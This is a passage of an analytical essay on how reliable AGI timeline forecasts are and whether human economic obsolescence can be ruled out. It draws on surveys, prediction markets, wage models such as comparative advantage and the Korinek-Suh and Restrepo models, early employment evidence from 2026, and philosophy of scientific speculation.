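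The same paper reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, which suggested that expertise was no help. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, later found that this result came from a misreading of the spreadsheet, which didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a column on how each person arrived at a prediction, for example from a model, a philosophical argument or an expert's authority, for a column on expertise. They agreed that it was an error.

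When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, those who worked on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This is unsurprising, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and it doesn't show which group is right. The original comparison also looked only at the dates people gave, so it could not have shown whether experts were more accurate.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including specialists in subjects such as AI and "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute compared their answers with what had happened. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred, and the AI specialists 24.6 per cent. One of these questions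 was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

An event with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happens, and the four questions about AI were not really separate tests, because language models improved at all these tasks together. Three years is also too short to count as long-range. Still, people with excellent records badly underestimated progress then, and in 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters have therefore been wrong about AI in both directions, since Simon predicted advances far too early and most of the tournament's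 participants predicted them too late.

### What forecasters say now

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed current estimates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND. They report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates in the past five years. They say language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed the work and checked the facts.

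In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, thirteen years earlier than in the same survey a year before. Their median estimate for the automation of all human labour was 2116, down from 2164. The answers also shifted by ten to fifteen years depending on how the question was worded, even when the definition stayed the same.

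The gap of 69 years is strange, because a job is made up of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues say the later date includes the time businesses would need to adopt the machines, but both questions in the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. A better explanation is that many of the researchers had no settled opinion, and that the end of all jobs seemed more remote to them than a very capable machine.

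The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a newer panel in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it defined AGI as AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The condition matters, because half of 80 per cent is only 40 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that experts think AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. (This is only approximate, since medians from two separate questions don't combine exactly.)

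Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has questions about when two kinds of AI will arrive. In late July 2026, the central date for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. To qualify, a single program has to pass a typed Turing test, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn to play an old video game. The central date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, score highly on written questions and programming, and assemble a model car from the instructions. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecast dates for questions like these were once fifty years away, but by 2025 were only about five years away.

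| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Same survey | Machines able to do every job | 2116 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees that it exists before 2100, to which they give 80% |
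| Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One program that passes four set tests | August 2028 | Someone tests and announces it |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that also handles images, sound and a model car | October 2032 | Same |

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, bases its forecasts on the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. A rate like this implies AGI much earlier than 2050, but only if the doubling continues and if the ability to complete longer tasks of the kind being measured leads to AGI.

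Much of the gap between the 2028 and 2116 forecasts comes from their different definitions. A person could consistently believe that a program will pass Metaculus's four tests in 2028 and that no machine will be able to do every job until 2116. But definitions don't explain all of the gap. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

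They also argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in several independent methods. But the methods are not fully independent, because the people who answer surveys also read Metaculus, and everyone involved hears about the same new models. A dramatic product launch could move all the estimates at once, whether or not it brought AGI closer. As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet check which method is best, because hardly any of these forecasts have come due.

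### What the forecasters assume

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, call people who expect AI to transform society *transformationalists* and their opponents *skeptics*. They think the two sides disagree mainly about the history and philosophy of technological change, and much less about the machines. They distinguish a strong and a weak form of each position. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

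According to Fisher and Severini, each camp has to take a position on three questions that science can't settle by proof. One is whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and whether people could recognise such intelligence. Another is how far ahead, and how far back in history, a forecaster should look. The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts his curve of progress at the Big Bang and continues it to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years and distrusts longer forecasts.

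Forecasters disagree about whether technological progress will speed up, continue steadily or slow down. Kurzweil expects it to speed up. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. But he thinks that new technologies take over from old ones, so that the curves join into a single exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that the whole process is an S-curve and that people are now near the middle.

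It is very hard to tell who is right from inside the curve. Suppose that something starts at a size of 1 and can't grow beyond *L*. On the standard S-curve, after a time in which pure exponential growth would have doubled it *n* times, its size is:

*L*/(1 + (*L* − 1)/2^*n*)

When *n* is 3, exponential growth gives 8. An S-curve with a limit of 1,000 gives 7.9, and one with a limit of 100 gives 7.5. Ordinary measurement errors could hide those differences. When *n* is 10, the three figures are 1,024, 506 and 91. The early data therefore fit all three curves, even though their later values differ widely.

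In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and estimated that the share of people using it would level off at about 72 per cent. Twenty years later, Fisher and Severini put the share in the United States at around 92 per cent. Modis had said that his figure was only notional, but it shows that sceptics who expect growth to slow can misjudge the limit as badly as enthusiasts who expect none.

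Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, published in 2020, which found that research productivity was halving about every thirteen years. At that rate, research effort would have to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year just to keep progress steady. This counts against the view that progress will accelerate by itself, but it doesn't show that progress must slow down, because research effort has grown a great deal. A transformationalist can add that AI systems will soon do much of the research, but that assumes a good part of what she set out to prove.

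Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof. To show that AGI is near, they say, transformationalists must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will go on working much as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. A strong transformationalist must be certain of all three, and Fisher and Severini regard such certainty as closer to faith than to science.

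Fisher and Severini are right about certainty. If a person gives three independent claims an 80 per cent chance each, the chance that all three are true is only 51 per cent. But the third claim, that progress will be exponential, is stronger than it needs to be. If AGI requires a finite number of discoveries, steady progress will get there eventually, and slowing progress may too if it doesn't stop too soon. Exponential growth is needed mainly for an early date. A skeptic who says AGI will never arrive must also be confident that progress will stop short of it and that nobody will restart it. Evidence can also tell us a little more about these questions than Fisher and Severini suggest. Another twenty years of data on research productivity should change some minds, though it would not prove either side right.

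Fisher and Severini's worry about surveys is stronger. In his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had already absorbed ideas like Kurzweil's. In the survey they examine, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's own organisers. They don't show where the experts got their predicted dates, but such a sample could easily lean towards people who already took AGI seriously.

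They also point out that a forecast of AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that believe AGI is coming spend more on it, because each has a reason to build it before its rivals do. A belief that AGI is impossible would presumably have the opposite effect. Astronomers' forecasts, by contrast, don't affect how the Moon moves.

### If the forecasts are unreliable

People often cite the poor record of AI forecasts as a reason to expect AGI late or never. The law professor Ryan Calo, citing an overwhelming scientific consensus, claimed that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from matching all aspects of human cognition. David Friedman replied in Cato Unbound in 2018 that, before AlphaGo showed it was the strongest Go player in the world, the consensus had been that a program able to beat the human champion was at least five to ten years away. Nobody knew how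 to write a program with human-level intelligence, Friedman argued, so one could come next week, next century or never. He thought a confident prediction about AI a century ahead was "worth very nearly nothing".

Friedman didn't reject every forecast, since he still thought human-level AI unlikely within a decade or two. But his reply to Calo is right, because people who can't foresee discoveries can't rule them out either. Someone who says "not this century" is predicting the outcome of more than seventy years of research, most of it by people who haven't been born yet. The failures of Simon and Adams are reasons to distrust that prediction as well as the prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030.

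The claim that AGI will never arrive is an even longer-range forecast. If AGI never arrives, it doesn't arrive this century, so "never" can't be more probable than "not this century". Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100 can't consistently give "never" more than 60 per cent, and should give it less if she thinks AGI might arrive in 2150. "Never" also can't be confirmed in any year, whereas forecasts for 2030 can be checked in January 2031. The only way to say "never" without forecasting what people will discover is to prove that logic or physical law rules AGI out, as physicists did for perpetual motion.

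Great uncertainty about a date doesn't make the date later. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI an even chance of arriving within forty years. The first is two-thirds sure that it will take between 30 and 53 years. The second is two-thirds sure only that it will take between 10 and 160. If each spreads her uncertainty along a bell curve on a scale of ratios, so that half as long and twice as long are equally likely, the results are:

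| | Within 10 years | More than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| Second forecaster | 16% | 25% |

A forecaster who knows less about when AGI will arrive has to take both an early and a late arrival more seriously. So a sceptic who says nobody has any idea when AGI will come can't also say it is safely far away.

The effect is less symmetrical for very early dates. If someone expects AGI in two years and then loses confidence, she can't move any probability into the past, so most of her new uncertainty has to go into later years. Doubts about forecasting should therefore trouble someone who is sure AGI will arrive in 2028 more than someone who gives that date a small chance.

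Brooks (2017), a roboticist, thinks that forecasters tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, an adage he takes from the futurist Roy Amara. His example is GPS, which the American military wanted for placing bombs precisely. The first satellites went up in 1978, but the programme was nearly cancelled several times, and the military did not generally accept it until the early 2000s. GPS now helps to synchronise the American electricity grid and helps farmers decide which seeds to plant in which part of a field, uses that its designers never considered.

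If Amara was right, his adage counts against both "AGI by 2030" and "never". But he didn't specify when the short run ends, so almost any history fits the adage. Brooks also admits that people don't underestimate every technology in the long run. He believes that AGI is possible in principle but much further away than most commentators say, and that human beings may not be clever enough to build it. As evidence, he said in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Language models have since made that evidence out of date, so his forecast could still be correct but now needs other support.

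People who discard all the published forecasts about AGI can still judge some dates more likely than others. If a weather forecaster turns out to be guessing, people who ignore her still know that snow is unlikely in July. For AGI, they might start with how often ambitious research succeeds, as Davidson did, and then adjust for what machines can do now. That may well leave them with a low probability for 2030, but it will not make them anywhere near certain that AGI will never come.

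## Whether human obsolescence can be ruled out

If nobody can rule out AGI, anyone who claims that humans cannot become obsolete needs a reason that would hold even if AGI arrived. Economists have offered several such reasons, and how strong they are depends on what "obsolete" means.

### Outperformed, unpaid or no longer in charge

Human obsolescence can mean three things. Machines may do a task better than any person can. They may leave people unable to earn a living by working. Or they may take over the important decisions, so that people no longer direct events.

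Being outperformed, losing paid work and losing control can each happen without the others. No human player has had a realistic chance against the best chess programs for about twenty years, but grandmasters still earn money by playing one another. Clarke expected people to keep playing, and in his 1968 essay for Playboy he asked whether anyone really imagined that they would give up chess once all the grandmasters were electronic. A shareholder who has never worked can still vote to dismiss the managers, and many employees earn good wages while others make all the important decisions.

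A machine would not put people out of work or out of power just by being more intelligent than they are. A government minister takes advice from people who know far more than she does, but she still makes the decisions because the law gives her the authority. Whether people would keep such authority over machines depends on laws, on who owns the machines, and on whether the machines follow instructions. Clarke quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who thought that if machines became nearly as intelligent as people, they would not stop there. Minsky left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to". People might willingly hand over decisions to machines, one at a time, because the machines made better ones. The economic arguments can't rule this out, since they are only about wages.

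Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, argues that people can't become obsolete because machines replace jobs, not people. The cart put porters out of work, he writes, and people went on to travel the world on wheels. He adds that nobody has much reason to build a machine to ride the Tour de France, because people enjoy watching human riders suffer on the mountain roads. He is right that motorcycles don't spoil bicycle races, but his list of human activities also includes composing music and making films, which some people do for a living. A composer who can no longer sell her music may keep writing it, but she still needs an income.

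### Clarke's unsaleable talents

Clarke predicted that, long before the late twenty-first century, the talents of the average man, and even of the superior one, would be "as unsalable in the market place as his muscle power".

Muscle power is a good comparison because it has a price. Someone turning a crank can deliver about 75 watts, which over eight hours adds up to 0.6 kilowatt-hours. That much electricity costs an American household about ten cents. Builders and nurses earn far more for physical work because their employers are paying them to know what to do with their muscles. Clarke thought machines would eventually make this knowledge almost as cheap as muscle power.

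Clarke made an exception for a few jobs, such as handyman, gardener, construction worker and fisherman. No two tasks in these jobs are quite the same, so they require dexterity and alertness, though Clarke thought they required little intelligence. He doubted that even these jobs would last, because he expected trained apes to take many of them. Societies would then have to organise themselves around "full unemployment".

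Clarke's exceptions have held up fairly well, since machines in 2026 are much better at translation than at plumbing, though nobody has trained apes to do the work. His reason for the exceptions was weak. He wrote that one cannot easily picture a robot doing these jobs, which is close to the inference he mocked the buggy-whip maker for making.

### The record of new jobs

Clarke accepted that automation had so far created many more jobs than it had destroyed, and he suspected this would continue for some decades. Many people expect it to continue indefinitely. Machines took over weaving, most farm work and much clerical work, and each time people found other jobs, including many that nobody had foreseen.

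No machine has yet left most people without work. That supports the conclusion that none will only if we have grounds to think that future machines will resemble past ones in the relevant way, and the argument from present limits has the same requirement. Every machine so far has been able to do only some of the things people do, so workers who lost one job could move to another that still needed a person. If a machine could do everything people do, there would be no such jobs left.

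Like people, horses remained useful when machines first spread. Railways gave them more work, because goods had to get to and from the stations, but lorries and tractors later took over most of it. Unlike horses, people can vote and learn new trades, but learning a new trade is less of an advantage if a machine can learn it sooner.

The new jobs may also be made up of old tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work down into very small tasks and argue that innovation only recombines them. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before the job existed. A machine that could do each of the small tasks could do the new job as soon as somebody thought of it.

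The record covers many industries and countries and is still good evidence about machines that automate part of the work, but it provides much less evidence about machines that could do all of it.

### Reports and meals

Comparative advantage is a better argument because it is supposed to hold even if machines are better at everything. The economist David Ricardo used it in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade with another that produces every good more efficiently.

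Suppose that a machine costs $1 an hour to run and can make either 100 reports or 50 meals in that hour. In the same time, a person can make either one report or five meals. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up a fifth of a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in meals.

Suppose one machine and ten people need 50 meals. If the machine spends an hour cooking them, the people can write ten reports in that time. If the people cook the meals instead, the machine can write 100 reports. Everyone can be better off when people do the job at which they are least bad. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a similar reply to those who say that an AGI would have no more use for people than people have for ants. The reply is that even a vastly superior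 machine could be doing other things with its time, so it might still gain by trading with us.

Now suppose anyone can have another copy of the machine for $1 an hour. Competition will push the price of a meal down to 2 cents, so the person will earn 10 cents an hour by cooking. She still has a comparative advantage in meals, since she would earn only 1 cent an hour by writing reports. Someone can therefore have a comparative advantage in a job and still not earn enough from it to live on.

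The figure of 10 cents assumes that people can add machines without raising their cost, that prices fall to cost, that ingredients are free, that the machine's meals are as good as hers, and that customers don't care who cooked them.

Whether 10 cents an hour is too little depends on what she has to buy. An hour's pay buys five meals, as many as she could have cooked in that time without machines, or ten reports, when she could have written only one. If she needed nothing else, the machines would have made her better off. But if she has to rent a room on land that the machines' owners also want, and the room costs $10 a day, she would have to work a hundred hours to pay for each day's rent.

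She would do better if machines were scarce. Suppose a shortage of chips limits their number, all of them write reports, and each report sells for $1. A machine then earns $100 an hour, and its owner will switch it to cooking only if meals sell for more than $2. The price of a meal can rise to $2, so she can earn up to $10 an hour. She can never earn more than a tenth of what a machine earns, because she cooks a tenth as fast. This protection lasts only as long as the shortage, and people have a strong reason to end the shortage because a machine costs $1 an hour and earns $100.

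A preference for human work could protect a cook's income for longer. If enough diners will pay $4 for a meal because a person cooked it, she can earn $20 an hour no matter how cheap the machines become. The diners also need an income, perhaps from owning machines.

### The last tasks that need people

Another argument is that some essential tasks will always need people. If machines do nine steps of a ten-step job and a person does the tenth, the person limits how fast the job gets done. Her work becomes more valuable as the other nine steps get cheaper.

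Korinek and Suh built a model to find out when this would keep wages up. They define AGI strictly, as the ability to perform every task that humans can perform. In the model, machines take over the simplest tasks first, where "simple" means needing little computing power. People are worth more than machines for as long as enough tasks need them. Once machines can do too large a share of the tasks, some people have to take jobs that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn. If *K* is the amount of capital, which here means machines, and *L* is the amount of labour, this happens when the automated share reaches:

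(*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the share is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In one example with that ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of the tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. This returns them to their level before any automation, even though output has grown elevenfold.

That example holds the amount of capital fixed. If people build more machines as automation advances, the danger point moves further away, so wages depend on how quickly capital grows compared with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated this in four scenarios.

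| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | They collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then recover once there is enough capital |

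The last scenario shows why relying on bottlenecks is risky. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages may fall if automation happens too quickly, even if machines never take over every task.

Wages keep rising in the first scenario because the supply of harder tasks never runs out. The model doesn't show that the real supply is endless, and Korinek and Suh note that human brains have finite computing power, which is a reason to doubt that it is. Human work could also remain essential if people refuse to let machines do certain jobs. So anyone who says there will always be essential work for people is predicting either what machines won't be able to do or what societies won't allow.

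### A wage set by the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes there is no such limit. He supposes that people learn how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, which is how he defines AGI, and that the supply of computing power grows without end. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and literature. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or pays ever higher prices for it, but it can grow without more supplementary work.

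In this model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of this work for people alone. If only people grew food, the amount of food would stay fixed while everything else increased, and eventually using machines to grow food would become worthwhile too. Likewise, in the kitchen example, machines that anyone can copy end up making both reports and meals.

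A person who does work that machines also do then earns the value of the computing power she saves:

wage = *A* × CEU

Here *A* is the output added by one unit of computing power, and CEU, for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power a machine would need to do the most demanding work she can do. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than this, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate those jobs. Since *A* and CEU both level off, wages stop growing while output keeps growing, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

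Restrepo illustrates this with estimates of computing power. He puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains total about 10^26, so by this measure human brains still account for nearly all computing power. He cites 10^54 as a possible long-run total for machines, which would reduce the human share to less than one part in 10^26.

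The brain's computing power may be a poor guide to wages, however. Korinek and Suh note that a basic computer can do a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If machines can also do a person's hardest work with far less computing power than her brain uses, her wage will be lower and labour's share of income will shrink much earlier than the comparison suggests.

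Restrepo also concludes, more optimistically, that total wages after AGI will be at least as high as before it. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them in would increase the economy's output, so an efficient economy must already pay them as much. The argument fails if something else is scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for it. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would rise even if it didn't, though that gain could go to landowners rather than workers.

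Restrepo's conclusion is consistent with the collapse of wages in Korinek and Suh's model. He compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power, and in Korinek and Suh's example wages also end up no lower than they would be without machines. Workers lose the premium they earned while machines were plentiful but could not yet do some of the essential work. Workers today already earn some of that premium, so their wages could fall a long way without contradicting either model. A result about total wages also doesn't guarantee any particular worker's pay. If computing power is plentiful but people still have to learn how to use it, Restrepo expects sudden falls in pay as one skill after another becomes replaceable.

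### Work that people want people to do

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society keeps for people even though machines could do them, such as priest or judge. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible.

Restrepo doubts that people will insist on the human touch if an AI therapist works as well as the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He thinks that enough computing power could make up for whatever the machine lacked. This is plausible when a customer wants a result, such as a correct diagnosis, but not when the customer wants a person to have done the work. For example, a robot's ride over an Alpine pass would not be a human achievement, however much computing power the robot had.

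Unlike the argument from present limits, the argument that people will prefer human workers doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything, so better machines wouldn't make it false. But the preference may support too few jobs. Fewer than 200 riders start the Tour de France, and millions of people watch them. To employ most adults, the preference would have to be strong in large occupations such as teaching, nursing and catering, where customers care about the result as well as the person. People also give up such preferences for lower prices and convenience, as bank customers did when they began to use cash machines. Nobody knows how much extra people would pay for a human teacher if an equally good machine cost almost nothing.

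### Employment in 2026

The best-known evidence that AI is already putting people out of work comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of American firms up to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4 per cent in the 20 per cent of occupations most exposed to AI.

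Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. This left it 19 per cent below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper based on government records, reports a similar pattern. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared.

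Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but that higher rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

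Both findings could be correct. A graduate who can't get a programming job and waits tables instead doesn't appear in payroll counts of programmers but is not unemployed. A household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than a payroll database does, so it could miss a modest effect.

Economists also disagree about the cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and that he suspects remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence for this, since unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they allow for remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and they don't claim that AI caused the rest.

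Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise as firms sought people to supervise the machines, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too. In an experiment in the same survey, managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context. This fits the idea that people keep the tasks machines do poorly, but the managers were judging the AI of 2026.

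None of this shows what will happen in the long run. The gap for young workers could close even if AI caused it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares established firms with new ones in 84 American industries from 1978 to 1998 and argues that job losses show up before job creation. If that is true of AI, the early figures will look worse than the later ones.

Good wage figures could be just as misleading. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are close to their highest level ever when machines can do 80 per cent of the tasks, but shortly afterwards they fall by 85 per cent.

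## What speculation owes to present evidence

In Korinek and Suh's example, workers who watched only their pay would get no warning that it was about to collapse. Anyone who warned them would have to go beyond the pay figures, and a critic could accuse that person of speculating. The critic might mean that people should assert no more than their evidence supports, that they should not investigate ideas that lack evidence, or that they should not act on such ideas. People often treat these three rules as one.

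A doctor who suspects meningitis can have enough evidence to test for the disease, and even to treat it, without having enough to tell the patient that he has it. If he is seriously ill, she will usually give him antibiotics before the test results arrive, because a day's delay could kill him and an unnecessary dose does little harm.

The rule against asserting claims without evidence is easy to defend, and it applies equally to "machines will replace us by 2040" and "machines never will". A ban on investigating ideas that lack evidence would be self-defeating, because nobody could gather the evidence. Whether to act on an idea depends on both the evidence and how bad the consequences of being wrong would be.

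### Conjectures and their labels

Turing defended speculation immediately after forecasting that machines would do well at the imitation game by about 2000. He rejected the popular view that scientists move from one established fact to the next without conjecture. He wrote that conjectures suggest useful lines of research and can do no harm if people make clear which statements are proved and which are conjectures. He followed his own rule by writing "I believe" before his forecasts. He also said that his question was about imaginable computers, so testing the computers of 1950, which was already possible, would have answered a different question.

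Turing was too optimistic in saying that conjectures do no harm if they are clearly distinguished from proved facts, because that distinction can be lost when others repeat them. If a newspaper reports "Machines will think by 2000, says Turing", it has removed his "I believe", and its readers can't tell that he said it.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein has tried to work out when scientists may speculate. In *Scientific Speculation* (2019), he describes speculating as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them. In *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book on the subject, Schindler lists three views that Achinstein rejects. On the conservative view, which Isaac Newton professed, scientists should not speculate at all. Achinstein replies that Newton himself speculated. On the moderate view, they may speculate if they then test their ideas, but this leaves open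 how soon they must test them, which is a problem for a forecast about 2100. On the liberal view, which Achinstein associates with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, they may speculate as wildly as they like.

Achinstein himself thinks the right standards depend on what the speculator is trying to do and what she is in a position to know. Schindler complains that he never says clearly what those standards are. Currie (2020), in *Science & Speculation*, also thinks a lack of evidence is a poor guide to which speculations are worth having, and proposes judging them by their role in research.

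Achinstein is more exact about evidence. On a common definition, a fact *e* is evidence for a hypothesis *h* if it makes *h* more probable:

P(*h* | *e*) > P(*h*)

He thinks this asks too little. Buying a lottery ticket raises someone's chance of winning, but hardly anyone would call the purchase evidence that she will win. Achinstein also requires that, given *e*, there is probably an explanatory connection between the two. One may explain the other, or something else may explain both. If E(*h*, *e*) stands for such a connection, the condition is:

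P(E(*h*, *e*) | *e*) > 1/2

Under the weaker definition, nearly every new success in AI is evidence that AGI will arrive soon and nearly every failure is evidence that it won't, but much of this doesn't count as evidence under Achinstein's definition.

Schindler calls the account's threshold of one half arbitrary. He also objects that, if speculation depends on what a person knows, someone who discusses man-made climate change without having heard of the evidence for it is speculating, when he is just ignorant. In *Speculation*, another review of the book, Haufe (2019) thinks that the definition covers far too much. It includes an imaginary fluid that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used in 1855 to help with the mathematics of electricity, although Maxwell said plainly that the fluid was not even a hypothesis.

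A better example is Maxwell's defence of molecules in 1875, when nobody could observe them. According to Achinstein (2010), in *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory*, Maxwell looked for reasons to believe in molecules beyond their ability to explain how gases behave, since some other hypothesis might explain that just as well. Experiments on friction had shown that heat is a form of energy. A body gives off heat even when it is still and nothing else is near it, so Maxwell reasoned that the energy must be in the motion of parts too small to see. The laws of motion had already worked for planets and in the study of electricity, which was some reason to expect them to work for these parts too.

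Achinstein calls this kind of support *independent warrant*. It did not prove that molecules exist, but it made the idea more than a guess, and Maxwell could then work out the consequences. If the forces between molecules are small enough to ignore, for example, a gas with pressure *p*, volume *V* and total energy of motion *T* should obey:

*pV* = (2/3)*T*

If AGI were near, that would explain why companies spend so much on AI, but so would each company's fear of its rivals. The spending is therefore poor support for a forecast of AGI unless the forecaster has some other reason to believe the companies are right.

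### From "if" to "then"

Some claims are clearly labelled as speculation at the start of a sentence but lose that label by the end. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complained that this was common in debates about the ethics of nanotechnology, engineering on a scale of billionths of a metre. An "if-and-then" statement starts with a technology that might exist one day and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now.

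His starkest example is about immortality. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But some enthusiasts drop the condition and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. They are blaming someone who has accepted only a hypothetical for deaths that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

Nordmann thought that graphs of technological progress often help people forget the "if" in a forecast. For example, in 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could send 2 bits of information a minute to a computer. Four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, such devices might be as fast as natural speech by 2020.

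The two simplest ways to extend the trend both miss that date. If the speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have reached that of speech, about 150 words a minute, by around 2013. If it had kept growing by 38 bits every four years, patients in 2020 would have sent about 22 letters a minute. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The date in the minutes was therefore too early, though the technology did improve a great deal. Nordmann had also warned that spelling out words by concentrating was not a step towards reading thoughts. The newer devices don't read thoughts either, since they pick up the brain signals a person produces when trying to speak.

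Nordmann made a similar criticism of Nick Bostrom, who had written that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom added that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that Bostrom had gone from "we can't be sure that it won't happen" to treating the two outcomes as equally likely. He compared this to creationists' demand for equal time because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

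Nordmann is right that "nobody has shown it to be impossible" is far too weak a reason to prepare for something, because it is true of many things that will never happen. But he is a little unfair to Bostrom, whose point about 2050 doesn't require human-level AI to be as likely as not by then. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 per cent should also want to know what would happen if it arrived.

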